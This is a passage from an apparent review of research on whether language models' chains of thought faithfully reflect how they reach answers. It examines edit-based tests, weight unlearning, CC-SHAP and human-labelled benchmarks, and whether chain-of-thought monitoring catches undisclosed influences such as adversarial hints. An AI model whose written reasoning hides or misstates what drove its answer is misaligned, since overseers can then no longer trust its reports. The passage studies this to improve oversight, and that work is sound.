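The three scores broadly agree. The knowledge slope minus the reasoning slope is negative in 11 of the 12 combinations of edit and score, and significant in seven. For filler tokens scored by flips, the difference is negative mainly because the reasoning slope is positive (0.023), while the knowledge slope is almost zero (−0.002). In low-resource languages, models in that test relied less on their reasoning for reasoning questions, but no more for knowledge questions. Adding mistakes is the only edit that fits the full hypothesis on all three scores, with a significantly negative knowledge slope and a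 reasoning slope close to zero.

#### The exception for early answering

On reasoning questions, cutting the reasoning to its first third had less effect in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Controlling for text length barely changed the slopes, though length could plausibly have explained the difference because the same content takes more tokens in lower-resource languages. Resck and colleagues do not explain this exception.

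Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, seem to find the opposite on school maths problems. They revealed a model's reasoning in steps of 10% and plotted its accuracy at each step. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the area under the curve was 0.75 in English but 0.38 in Swahili. They interpret this as a greater need for the full text in Swahili. However, problems that the model gets wrong at every length also lower the area, even when cutting the text never changes the answer, so both results can be true.

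#### Maths problems outside English

Another study of maths problems found more reliance on the reasoning outside English, but its results still fit the flat slope for reasoning questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and counted how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer. The same 32-billion-parameter model did so in 12% of cases in English, 43% in German, 59% in Chinese, 60% in Swahili and 40% in Telugu. The rate was much lower in English than in the other languages, but it did not rise steadily as training text became scarcer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, English did not stand out, at 56%.

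### Why the log score, and what it costs

Resck and colleagues prefer the log-probability drop mainly because the plain drop in probability can't exceed the starting probability. If an edit removes two thirds of an answer's probability, the plain drop is 0.66 from a start of 0.99 but only 0.40 from a start of 0.60, while the log-probability drop is 1.10 both times. The log-probability drop also still distinguishes between edits once an answer has flipped, when most plain drops are close to 1.

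The cap makes little difference in these data, though. The average starting probability is 0.99 in English and 0.93 in Yoruba, so the largest possible average drop differs by only 0.06. A cap of this kind matters more in the maths study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. Removing the last third of the reasoning cut the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 26 percentage points in English and 20 in Swahili. But its accuracy started at about 96% in English and 46% in Swahili, so it lost 27% of its correct answers in English and 43% in Swahili.

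### How often and how strongly answers rely on reasoning

An average can rise because an edit affects more answers or because it affects each one more. If 4 answers in 100 have a log-probability drop of 2.5 and the rest don't move, the average is 0.10. It is also 0.10 if 40 answers have a drop of 0.25. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

- average reliance ≈ share of answers that move × average drop among those that move

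An answer counts as moved if its log-probability drops by more than 0.01, about a 1% fall in its probability. On knowledge questions, a planted mistake moved 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among the answers that moved, the size of the drop showed no significant trend across languages. So the models relied on their reasoning more often in low-resource languages, but not more strongly when they did.

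On reasoning questions, the average stayed flat because two opposite trends cancelled out. As resource level fell, mistakes moved a larger share of answers, by about 16 percentage points between English and Yoruba according to the fitted slope, but moved each one less. The hypothesis predicts no change on these questions, and this cancellation supports it less than two flat trends would have.

The low threshold also makes the share depend on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a mistake divides the odds of the original answer by three. An answer that starts at 0.9999 falls to 0.9997 and isn't counted, while one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.75 and is counted. In English, 7% of all answers start at 0.99 or below, compared with 37% in Yoruba, so some of the rise from 4% to 35% may reflect less certain answers rather than greater reliance on the text. Calculating the share separately for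 answers with similar starting probabilities would show how much of the rise this explains.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a chain of thought may be most informative in low-resource languages. But even in Yoruba, the mistake didn't change about two thirds of the answers to knowledge questions. A model can also rely on its chain of thought without disclosing in it everything that influenced the answer. Resck and colleagues cite work by Onyame and colleagues in which models tested in several languages almost never mentioned adversarial hints.

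### Confidence between and within languages

A model may rely more on its reasoning when it has less relevant knowledge, so lower confidence in the final answer might predict greater reliance. For knowledge questions with planted mistakes, the correlation between confidence and reliance is −0.97 across the eight language averages, but the average correlation within a single language is −0.01.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. Some invented numbers show how an association can disappear:

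| | Confident answers | Their average drop | Less confident answers | Their average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Yoruba | 60 | 1.30 | 40 | 1.30 |
| Both | 150 | 0.58 | 50 | 1.06 |

Within each language, confidence makes no difference to how much answers rely on the reasoning. Less confident answers seem to rely more on it in the combined row only because more of them are in Yoruba, which raises their average. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) warn against applying group trends to individuals. In one of their examples, people who drink more coffee could be less neurotic on average even if coffee makes every one of them more neurotic.

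A reader therefore can't use low confidence to identify the English answers that depend on their reasoning. The paradox also explains why confidence looks like the main link between resource level and reliance in one analysis but not in another. Adding final-answer probability to the regression removes 87% of the knowledge slope for mistakes, while comparing answers with similar starting confidence only changes the slope from −0.16 to −0.14. The regression can hardly separate confidence from resource level, because average confidence follows resource level so closely across the eight languages. For two other edits, adding confidence removes more than 100% of the slope. Confidence also can't explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions, because it rises with resource level at almost the same rate for both.

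Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on whole languages should produce exactly this pattern. But the Reliance Hypothesis concerns whether a model can recall a particular fact, which varies between questions in the same language. If confidence measured recall, less confident English answers should also have relied more on the reasoning. The problem is probably that the researchers measured confidence after the model had written its reasoning. By then, the text has usually settled the answer, and the median probability rounds to 1.00. Asking the model each question without reasoning would test recall more directly.

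### Whether selection could produce the pattern

Most of the missing outputs come from two models. Aya produced usable output for only 4% of Yoruba questions and Llama for 13%, compared with 53% for Gemma and 69% for Qwen. The questions with usable output may be unusual. The table compares these shares with each model's average rank correlation between resource level and the log-probability drop. A negative correlation means that the model relies more on its chain of thought in low-resource languages.

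| Model | Usable in Yoruba (%) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 4 | −0.49 | 0.07 | −0.56 |
| Llama | 13 | −0.36 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Gemma | 53 | −0.51 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Qwen | 69 | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

The fewer usable Yoruba outputs a model has, the larger its gap between knowledge and reasoning questions. With only four models, this order could be due to chance, but it is also the order selection would produce. Qwen, which has the most complete Yoruba data, shows almost no gap and, by this score, no rise in reliance on knowledge questions.

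The averaging adds to the problem because it gives every combination of model, subject and language equal weight. This prevents models with more outputs from dominating, but Aya and Llama then account for half the weight in Yoruba despite having about an eighth of the usable outputs. Aya has about seven usable outputs per subject. If one of these had a log-probability drop of 25, close to the largest the scoring allows, it would change the overall knowledge slope by about −0.025, roughly a sixth of the slope for mistakes.

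Removing Aya and Llama has a much greater effect on the log score than on the plain drop, as these knowledge slopes show:

| Edit | Log drop, all models | Log drop, Gemma and Qwen | Plain drop, all models | Plain drop, Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Filler tokens | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Adding mistakes | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
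| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.015 | −0.013 |

The direction stays the same for the last three edits, but most of the log slopes' size comes from the two models with the least data. For planted mistakes, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrinks from −0.17 to −0.06 and is no longer significant. It shrinks to −0.04 when the researchers keep only averages based on at least 30 outputs.

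Uneven editing is another possible cause. The editing model was told to change a single word, but it did so in only 67% of English cases and about half of Bengali and Swahili cases, and it sometimes rewrote or shortened the text. Controlling for how much of the text changed halves the knowledge slope for mistakes on the log score, to −0.08, and cuts it from −0.020 to −0.004 on the plain drop. Filler tokens avoid this problem because they need no editing model. With filler tokens, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant in 19 of 21 checks, the best record of any edit.

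Selection is less likely to account for the whole difference in how often answers move. Suppose that none of the unusable Yoruba answers would have moved, and that all of the unusable English ones would have:

- Yoruba: 0.35 × 35% ≈ 12%
- English: 0.97 × 4% + 3% ≈ 7%

Yoruba's figure is still higher, but the ratio falls from almost nine to less than two. The calculation assumes that usable shares are the same for knowledge questions as for the full set, and that the published rates are simple shares of outputs. If the rates instead give each model equal weight, Aya and Llama could be raising the Yoruba figure.

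There is therefore fairly good evidence that these models rely on their reasoning more often for knowledge questions in the lowest-resource languages. The evidence that this trend is limited to knowledge questions is weaker, and selection could have produced much of that gap. Some of the missing data may be recoverable, because an output without a boxed answer can still contain reasoning. Adding a fixed request for the answer after the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, would bring those cases back into the comparison.

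## Editing the text compared with editing the model's weights

Most of the edits described so far change the text a model reads, but not the knowledge stored in its weights. The correct answer to one OpenBookQA question is that the sun is responsible for plants sprouting, blooming and wilting. Suppose a model writes "Plants need sunlight to grow" and picks this option. If we delete the sentence, the model can still answer correctly because it learned the same fact in training. The deletion test would then show no effect, even though the model may have used that fact to answer.

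Tutek and colleagues therefore edit the model's weights. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from parametric faithfulness, where the written reasoning matches the knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer, whether or not the answer depends on that text.

### Making a model forget one step

The test has five stages:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, and again after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers match.
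2. They split the chain into sentences and choose one.
3. They train a copy of the model to forget that sentence.
4. They check that the copy has forgotten it and can still do other things.
5. They ask the copy the original question again, without any reasoning text.

The test then repeats this process with the next sentence, starting from the original model. The edited copy answers without reasoning text, so it has no written version of the forgotten fact to read.

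The training method is negative preference optimisation. If π is the probability the copy gives to the chosen text and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, training minimises:

- loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β), with β = 0.1

This lowers π, but less strongly as π falls, which limits the damage. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on four reasoning steps from other questions. Tutek and colleagues apply the forgetting only to content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because earlier attempts often damaged the model's ability to write reasoning. They also change only one matrix in each layer, of a kind that previous research had identified as storing facts.

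The result is checked with three measurements. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the sentence, and its average ranged from 19% to 72%. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the copy answers as before, and it was at least 94.8%. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, which never fell by more than 0.3 points.

The forgetting is partial by design, since a sentence with a probability of zero would probably mean the model was broken. It may also be weaker than the efficacy figures suggest. The published formula divides the probability of the whole sentence by its length, but the length cancels out when the formula compares the two models. If the researchers calculated efficacy this way, a 43% fall in the probability of a 20-token sentence is an average fall of less than 3% per token.

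### Unlearning and planted mistakes

Tutek and colleagues tested four models on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, and Sports asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. For comparison, the researchers also planted a mistake in the text. Each cell gives the percentage of chains that passed the unlearning test, then the percentage that passed the mistake test:

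| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning gave the higher score in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. But the chains had about five steps each, so unlearning had about five chances to change each answer, while the mistake test, as they describe it, altered a single step. If each attempt had a 15% chance of changing the answer, one attempt would give a score of 15% and five independent attempts would give 56%.

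Efficacy and the pass rate had an average correlation of 0.935. The researchers take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, because stronger forgetting changes more answers. But stronger training would also cause more accidental damage, which would produce the same correlation.

They also selected cases where the answer after reasoning had already changed and had the altered models write new reasoning. GPT-4o-mini judged that this reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of these cases, but the selection makes that result less informative. In a separate study of 100 questions, people rated how well a step supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the probability drop from unlearning the step, so a reader can't easily pick out the steps that score as important on the test.

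The method suits factual questions best, because unlearning a number or a multiplication sign would disrupt many unrelated calculations. The first stage also restricts the method to questions on which reasoning doesn't change the answer, which excludes the questions where the model depends most on its written reasoning.

### Forgetting something irrelevant

If training a model to forget anything can change its answer, a changed answer isn't good evidence about the reasoning step it was trained to forget. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* with two controls. The model unlearned irrelevant knowledge in one and text with shuffled words in the other. Both controls produced substantial parametric faithfulness scores. They also helped explain why scores varied so much with model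 size and chain length.

Tutek and colleagues' specificity figures allow a rough estimate of how often chains pass by accident. After forgetting a step, Llama-3-8B changed 4.3% of its answers to other StrategyQA questions. If the answer to the tested question had the same chance of changing by accident at each of five steps, about 20% of chains (1 − 0.957⁵) would pass by accident. The actual score was 31%. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 18%, compared with an actual score of 69%. The true accident rates could be higher, because the forgotten words are on the same topic as the tested question, or lower, if most accidental changes happen on a few uncertain questions.

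A control-adjusted score could remove this effect. Let F be the share of chains that pass when the model forgets real steps, and C the share that pass when it forgets control text. If real effects occur in a share r of chains, independently of accidents, then:

- F = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − C)
- so r = (F − C) / (1 − C)

With F = 50% and C = 30%, the adjusted score is 29%. The control would need the same efficacy and the same number of steps as the real chain. The number of steps matters because each one adds another chance of passing by accident. If that chance were 5% per step, 14% of three-step chains would pass by accident, compared with 40% of ten-step chains.

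The control with irrelevant facts estimates general damage. The control with shuffled words from the same step would also account for the topic's vocabulary becoming less probable. But a shuffled version of "Plants need sunlight to grow" still connects plants with sunlight, so making the model forget it might erase part of the relevant fact, and the adjustment would then be too large. It would be sensible to report results with both controls.

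Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model with two routes to an answer may still give that answer after losing one route. The bound holds only if the changes in the answer that they count come from losing the chosen step, and the controls make that doubtful. The same doubt applies to Zaman and Srivastava's argument, based on this test, that reasoning can be faithful without acknowledging a hint.

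### Self-consistency

A more basic objection to text edits predates the unlearning test. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests which change a model's input and compare its outputs measure only whether the outputs fit together. They call this self-consistency, and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce its answer with one set of parameters and a matching explanation with another, in which case the explanation wouldn't describe how the model reached the answer. They conclude that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and that even then it's unclear how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation must share.

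To show how far the existing tests disagree, they ran them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. One task was e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the counterfactual test, an explanation fails if an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. These are the percentages of explanations that passed for four of the models:

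| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual words | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Hints | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

Depending on the test, LLaMA 2 7B looks either almost entirely unfaithful or faithful about two thirds of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. A changed answer counts as faithful in the early answering, filler and mistake tests, but as unfaithful in the paraphrasing test. GPT-2's answers didn't change in any of the four, so it scored 0% on the first three and 100% on the paraphrasing test. If we count changed answers instead, LLaMA 2 7B's rates are very close across the four tests (53%, 57%, 58% and 53%).

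That closeness is worrying because a paraphrase should change far fewer answers than a mistake. On e-SNLI, the paraphrase changed more answers than the mistake in seven of the 11 models. These changes probably reflect unstable answers more than attention to the content of the reasoning. With reasoning, the models' accuracy on this task was only 32% to 42%, and guessing would give 33%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that scores from different tests aren't interchangeable, but it may exaggerate how much the tests would disagree on models that can do the task.

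Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which needs no edits. It uses Shapley values, which estimate each input token's contribution to an output by hiding different combinations of tokens. The measure compares the contributions to the answer with those to the explanation:

- CC-SHAP = cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions

If three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is about 0.46. Identical contributions give a score of 1. Parcalabescu and Frank say that this score, too, measures self-consistency, though they consider it closer to the model's inner workings.

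Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing the input shifts the model's output probabilities, we have learned something true about its reasoning process, even without looking inside the model. They add that examining the network's mechanisms doesn't automatically make a test robust, and that researchers may need a combination of tests.

This reply is convincing as far as evidence that the model relies on the text is concerned. When a model writes its reasoning first and then answers from it, a reliable effect of the text on the answer is a causal fact about the model, and "self-consistency" is too weak a name for it. The original objection still applies to the further claim that the text describes the process correctly. It also applies more strongly to explanations written after the answer, because they can't have caused the answer.

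### Tests inside the network

Recent work supports both sides of this exchange. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning, then removed the shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Across five models and four datasets, above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median fall only from 50% to 54%. Consistency between the two runs was therefore a poor guide to what drove the answer, as Parcalabescu and Frank would expect.

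Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than removing random ones. But Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and they read the features at the position of that answer. Some shared features may therefore encode the chosen option, and removing them would lower its probability even if the written reasoning had nothing to do with the choice. Looking inside the network doesn't by itself show whether the written reasoning affected the answer.

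Internal edits can also give lower scores than text edits. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six invented facts to follow, using made-up names. They changed one fact, ran the model again, and copied its internal activity at the altered step into the original run. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this changed the answer to the one implied by the altered step in 76.9% of cases. Replacing the name in the written step produced that answer in 88.2%. Among matched cases, only the text edit worked in 111, and only the internal edit worked in 14.

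Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the steps matter, but part of the gap could come from an incomplete internal edit. They replaced the activity at only one layer, so later tokens could still get the original name from the layers below. The same technique worked only 83% of the time when applied to the fact in the prompt, which the model had to use. Text edits scored lower than weight edits in most of Tutek and colleagues' comparisons but higher than activity edits in this study, so no single correction converts one kind of score into another.

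### Training on one test and measuring the others

Another way to compare tests is to train a model to do well on one and see whether its scores on the others rise. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the FaithMATE framework to do this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They used Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA, and measured six scores: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing, filler tokens, CC-SHAP and unlearning. The unlearning score here is the share of steps whose removal from the weights changes the answer.

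For each question, a model wrote 40 chains of thought. The researchers scored the chains on one test and picked the best and worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

Training on a text-edit score raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning score raised the text-edit scores and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are linked, but training on the unlearning score gives more consistent gains.

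Their figures support the link better than the difference. The success rates are 83% from text to weights and 85% from weights to text, but the second figure leaves out one Llama run on LogiQA in which all four text-edit scores fell. With that run included and CC-SHAP excluded, training on unlearning succeeded in 36 of 48 cases, compared with 40 of 48 in the other direction. The gains also depended heavily on which text edit the model was trained on. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly, while training on mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

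Training on one text-edit test didn't reliably improve scores on the others either. It raised another test's score in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on the mistake test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model scores well on the mistake test when its answers change and on the paraphrasing test when they stay the same.

Some of the shared gains may come from the training itself. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, whichever score the researchers used, and a model trained on randomly chosen chains might also improve on several tests. In the examples that Sun and colleagues inspected, most gains across text-edit scores came from reasoning that agreed better with the final answer. Before training, for instance, Qwen chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health but wrote that a spa trip might not help, whereas after training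 its text supported the choice. Better agreement makes the reasoning more useful to a reader, but it isn't evidence that the model reached its answer by that reasoning.

The tests also differ in running time. On one A100 processor, testing each example took about 0.04 seconds with filler tokens and 20 minutes with unlearning, nearly 30,000 times as long. Adding controls for irrelevant and shuffled text would roughly triple the time for unlearning.

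## Scoring the tests against known labels

Two faithfulness tests can agree and both be wrong, so to check whether a test detects unfaithful reasoning, we need cases where we already know which reasoning is faithful. Nobody knows this for an ordinary chain of thought, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers have tried two main ways to get these labels. They edit a model so that they know why it gives an answer, or they ask people to read the reasoning and label it.

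### Two edited models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get known labels by editing the model. For example, they alter one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies answer "No", but for different reasons. For the Berlin copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore a faithful explanation, and "No, because London is the capital of France" is an unfaithful one.

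They then give the Berlin copy each explanation in turn and run a faithfulness test on both. A good test should give the Berlin explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, with half a point for a tie:

- D = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 if F(e) > F(e′), ½ if F(e) = F(e′), 0 otherwise ]

Here n is the number of pairs, F is the test's score on the edited model, e is the explanation that fits that model, and e′ is the explanation that fits the other copy. A perfect test has a D of 1, and a test that scores at random has a D of 0.5.

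In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence in the prompt, such as "New Fact: Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling". The explanations are synthetic, so the model reads them but didn't write them. There are four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects in a category, and answering StrategyQA questions that combine several facts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen first in each cell:

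| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

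The filler tokens test is the only one that scores above 0.5 by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. The adding mistakes test often scores close to chance.

### Ties and the two versions of the paper

These results come from a revised version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper and are much more favorable to the tests than those in the first version. In the first abstract, they reported that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline. The published abstract instead names filler tokens as the best test overall and notes that performance varies across tasks and models.

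One change was in how they counted ties. The first version gave a test credit only when the faithful explanation scored strictly higher, so a tie counted as a failure. This matters little for a probability drop, which almost never takes exactly the same value twice, but it ruins a yes/no score. Here is an invented example for the Berlin copy:

| | Berlin explanation | London explanation |
|---|---|---|
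| Probability of "No" with the explanation | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "No" with "..." in its place | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability drop | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Answer flips | no | no |

The probability drop ranks the pair correctly. The flip score is 0 for both explanations, and the old rule counts this tie as a failure even though the test didn't rank the wrong explanation higher.

Under that rule, guessing with a yes/no score succeeds at most 25% of the time, not 50%. If each explanation has a chance q of causing a flip, whether or not it is faithful, the faithful one wins outright with probability q × (1 − q), which is never more than 0.25 and is close to 0 when flips are rare. In the first version, the filler test scored 0.008 with flips and 0.824 with probability drops. In the revised version, the figures for Qwen on fact-checking are 0.500 and 0.828. If both versions used the same pairs,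 the flip score picked the faithful explanation in 0.8% of them, picked the wrong one in another 0.8%, and tied in the remaining 98.4%, so it gave almost no information about which explanation was faithful but didn't favor the wrong one.

The revised results still favour probability drops over flip scores. On Qwen, the drop had higher diagnosticity in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four text edits on each of four tasks. Its advantage was largest for filler tokens and early answering. For paraphrasing, the flip score did better on three of the four tasks.

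Ties can't explain every change between the versions. Filler tokens originally scored 0.280 on Gemma and 0.824 on Qwen. Even if every failed pair on Gemma had been a tie, half credit would raise the score only to 0.640, but Gemma's revised score is 0.893. Something else in the calculation or the data must have changed. The Gemma result deserves some caution because it moved from well below chance to near the top of the table.

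### What the filler score compares

The success of filler tokens also looks different once we write out the comparison. The test's score is the fall in the answer's probability, p − p′. Zaman and Srivastava tried a variant that replaces the whole explanation with a single "...", as in the example above. The prompt after this edit is then identical for the two explanations. As long as both lead the model to the same answer, p′ is identical too, and it cancels:

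- F(e) − F(e′) = (p(e) − p′) − (p(e′) − p′) = p(e) − p(e′)

The comparison therefore depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident before any edit. The published scores are consistent with this. On fact-checking with Qwen, the variant scored 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks, and on analogies it scored 0.786 with each of the five.

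The original filler test replaces each character with three dots, so p′ can differ between the explanations only if their lengths differ. Removing the length difference raised the score from 0.828 to 0.948 on fact-checking and from 0.561 to 0.786 on analogies. Early answering also sometimes leaves the same text for both explanations. In the hurling example, the first third of the explanation is "Satchel Paige profess", which would be the same whatever sport came later.

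A high diagnosticity for filler tokens is therefore good evidence that a model is more confident after reading text that is consistent with the fact in its prompt. It is much weaker evidence that replacing reasoning with filler reveals how the model used that reasoning. A harder and more relevant test would compare two explanations that are both consistent with the model's facts, where one is the real reason and the other is an afterthought.

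The same arithmetic may weaken the paraphrasing test. It scores an explanation as 1 − (p − p′), so a faithful explanation that starts with a higher p has further to fall, which lowers its score. On the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model, the test's results were below 0.5 on all four tasks and as low as 0.117 on counting.

### How well the edits took

The labels are right only if the edits worked. If the Berlin copy still treats Paris as the capital, neither explanation describes how it reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits with perplexity, assuming that an edited model should assign lower perplexity to the explanation that fits its new fact. This held for nearly all pairs on fact-checking but for fewer than half on analogies, probably because the new facts contradicted what the models had learned about well-known capitals. Because most analogy pairs failed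 this check, the scores on that task are hard to interpret, including CC-SHAP's 0.94 on one model and 0.32 on the other.

They also repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the model's weights. It worked better than the prompt on analogies and counting but much worse on fact-checking. Failed edits could explain why the filler score on fact-checking fell from 0.828 to 0.498. But the score also fell on counting, from 0.630 to 0.496, where the edits were more successful.

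When Qwen wrote its own explanations, filler tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and paraphrasing scored highest. Zaman and Srivastava found no statistically significant difference overall between synthetic and model-written explanations. Many of the model-written explanations didn't reflect the edits, so their labels are less reliable. But filler tokens have so far scored highest mainly with synthetic explanations and with facts stated in the prompt.

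It also depends on the model. These are the filler scores for three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| 32 billion | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| 72 billion | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

The edits were generally more successful in the larger models, but no test improved steadily with model size. On analogies, the filler test looked valid with the smallest model but ranked most pairs backwards with the largest.

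Diagnosticity also doesn't work for every kind of test. A hint test requires the model to write new reasoning after the prompt changes, so researchers can't run it on an explanation supplied from outside.

### Labels from human readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human labels instead in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They took 378 questions from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two annotators with expertise in language-model reasoning labelled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, and marked the steps that made a chain unfaithful.

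The annotators looked for post-hoc reasoning and for "spurious" chains, whose steps don't really connect the question to the answer. Shen and colleagues divided these two broad faults into eight signs. The most common were skipping a step (24% of cases) and explaining only what favours the chosen option (20%). Under the instructions, a chain with mistakes could still be faithful.

The two annotators first worked alone, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and finally checked each other's labels. Cohen's kappa at the end was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. That is very high, but by then the annotators had discussed their disagreements and thrown out the cases they couldn't settle, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree without discussing the cases.

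Shen and colleagues used these labels to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, mainly by F1:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. A language model that judged whole chains usually did best, with an F1 of 78% for Llama's chains on LogiQA.

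A method can get a fairly high F1 even if it can't tell faithful chains from unfaithful ones. If 30% of chains are unfaithful and a method flags every chain, its precision is 30%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 46%. Early answering had an F1 of 49% on the same Llama chains, but its kappa with the human labels was −0.11, which means it agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. Adding mistakes had a kappa of 0.54 on Llama's algebra answers but only 0.02 on its biomedical answers.

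### AUROC and the step-removal score

AUROC avoids the choice of a cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. Here, unfaithful chains are the positive cases, and a tie earns half credit:

- AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ × P(s₁ = s₀)

In this formula, s₁ is the suspicion score of a random unfaithful chain and s₀ that of a random faithful one. Suppose two unfaithful chains score 0.8 and 0.3, and three faithful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, the unfaithful chain scores higher in four and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Diagnosticity is the same calculation restricted to matched pairs, whereas AUROC also compares chains written for different questions.

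*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* used AUROC to audit FaithCoT-Bench. One of the scores in the benchmark's released data comes from deleting steps. If the chain C has T steps and a is the model's answer, then:

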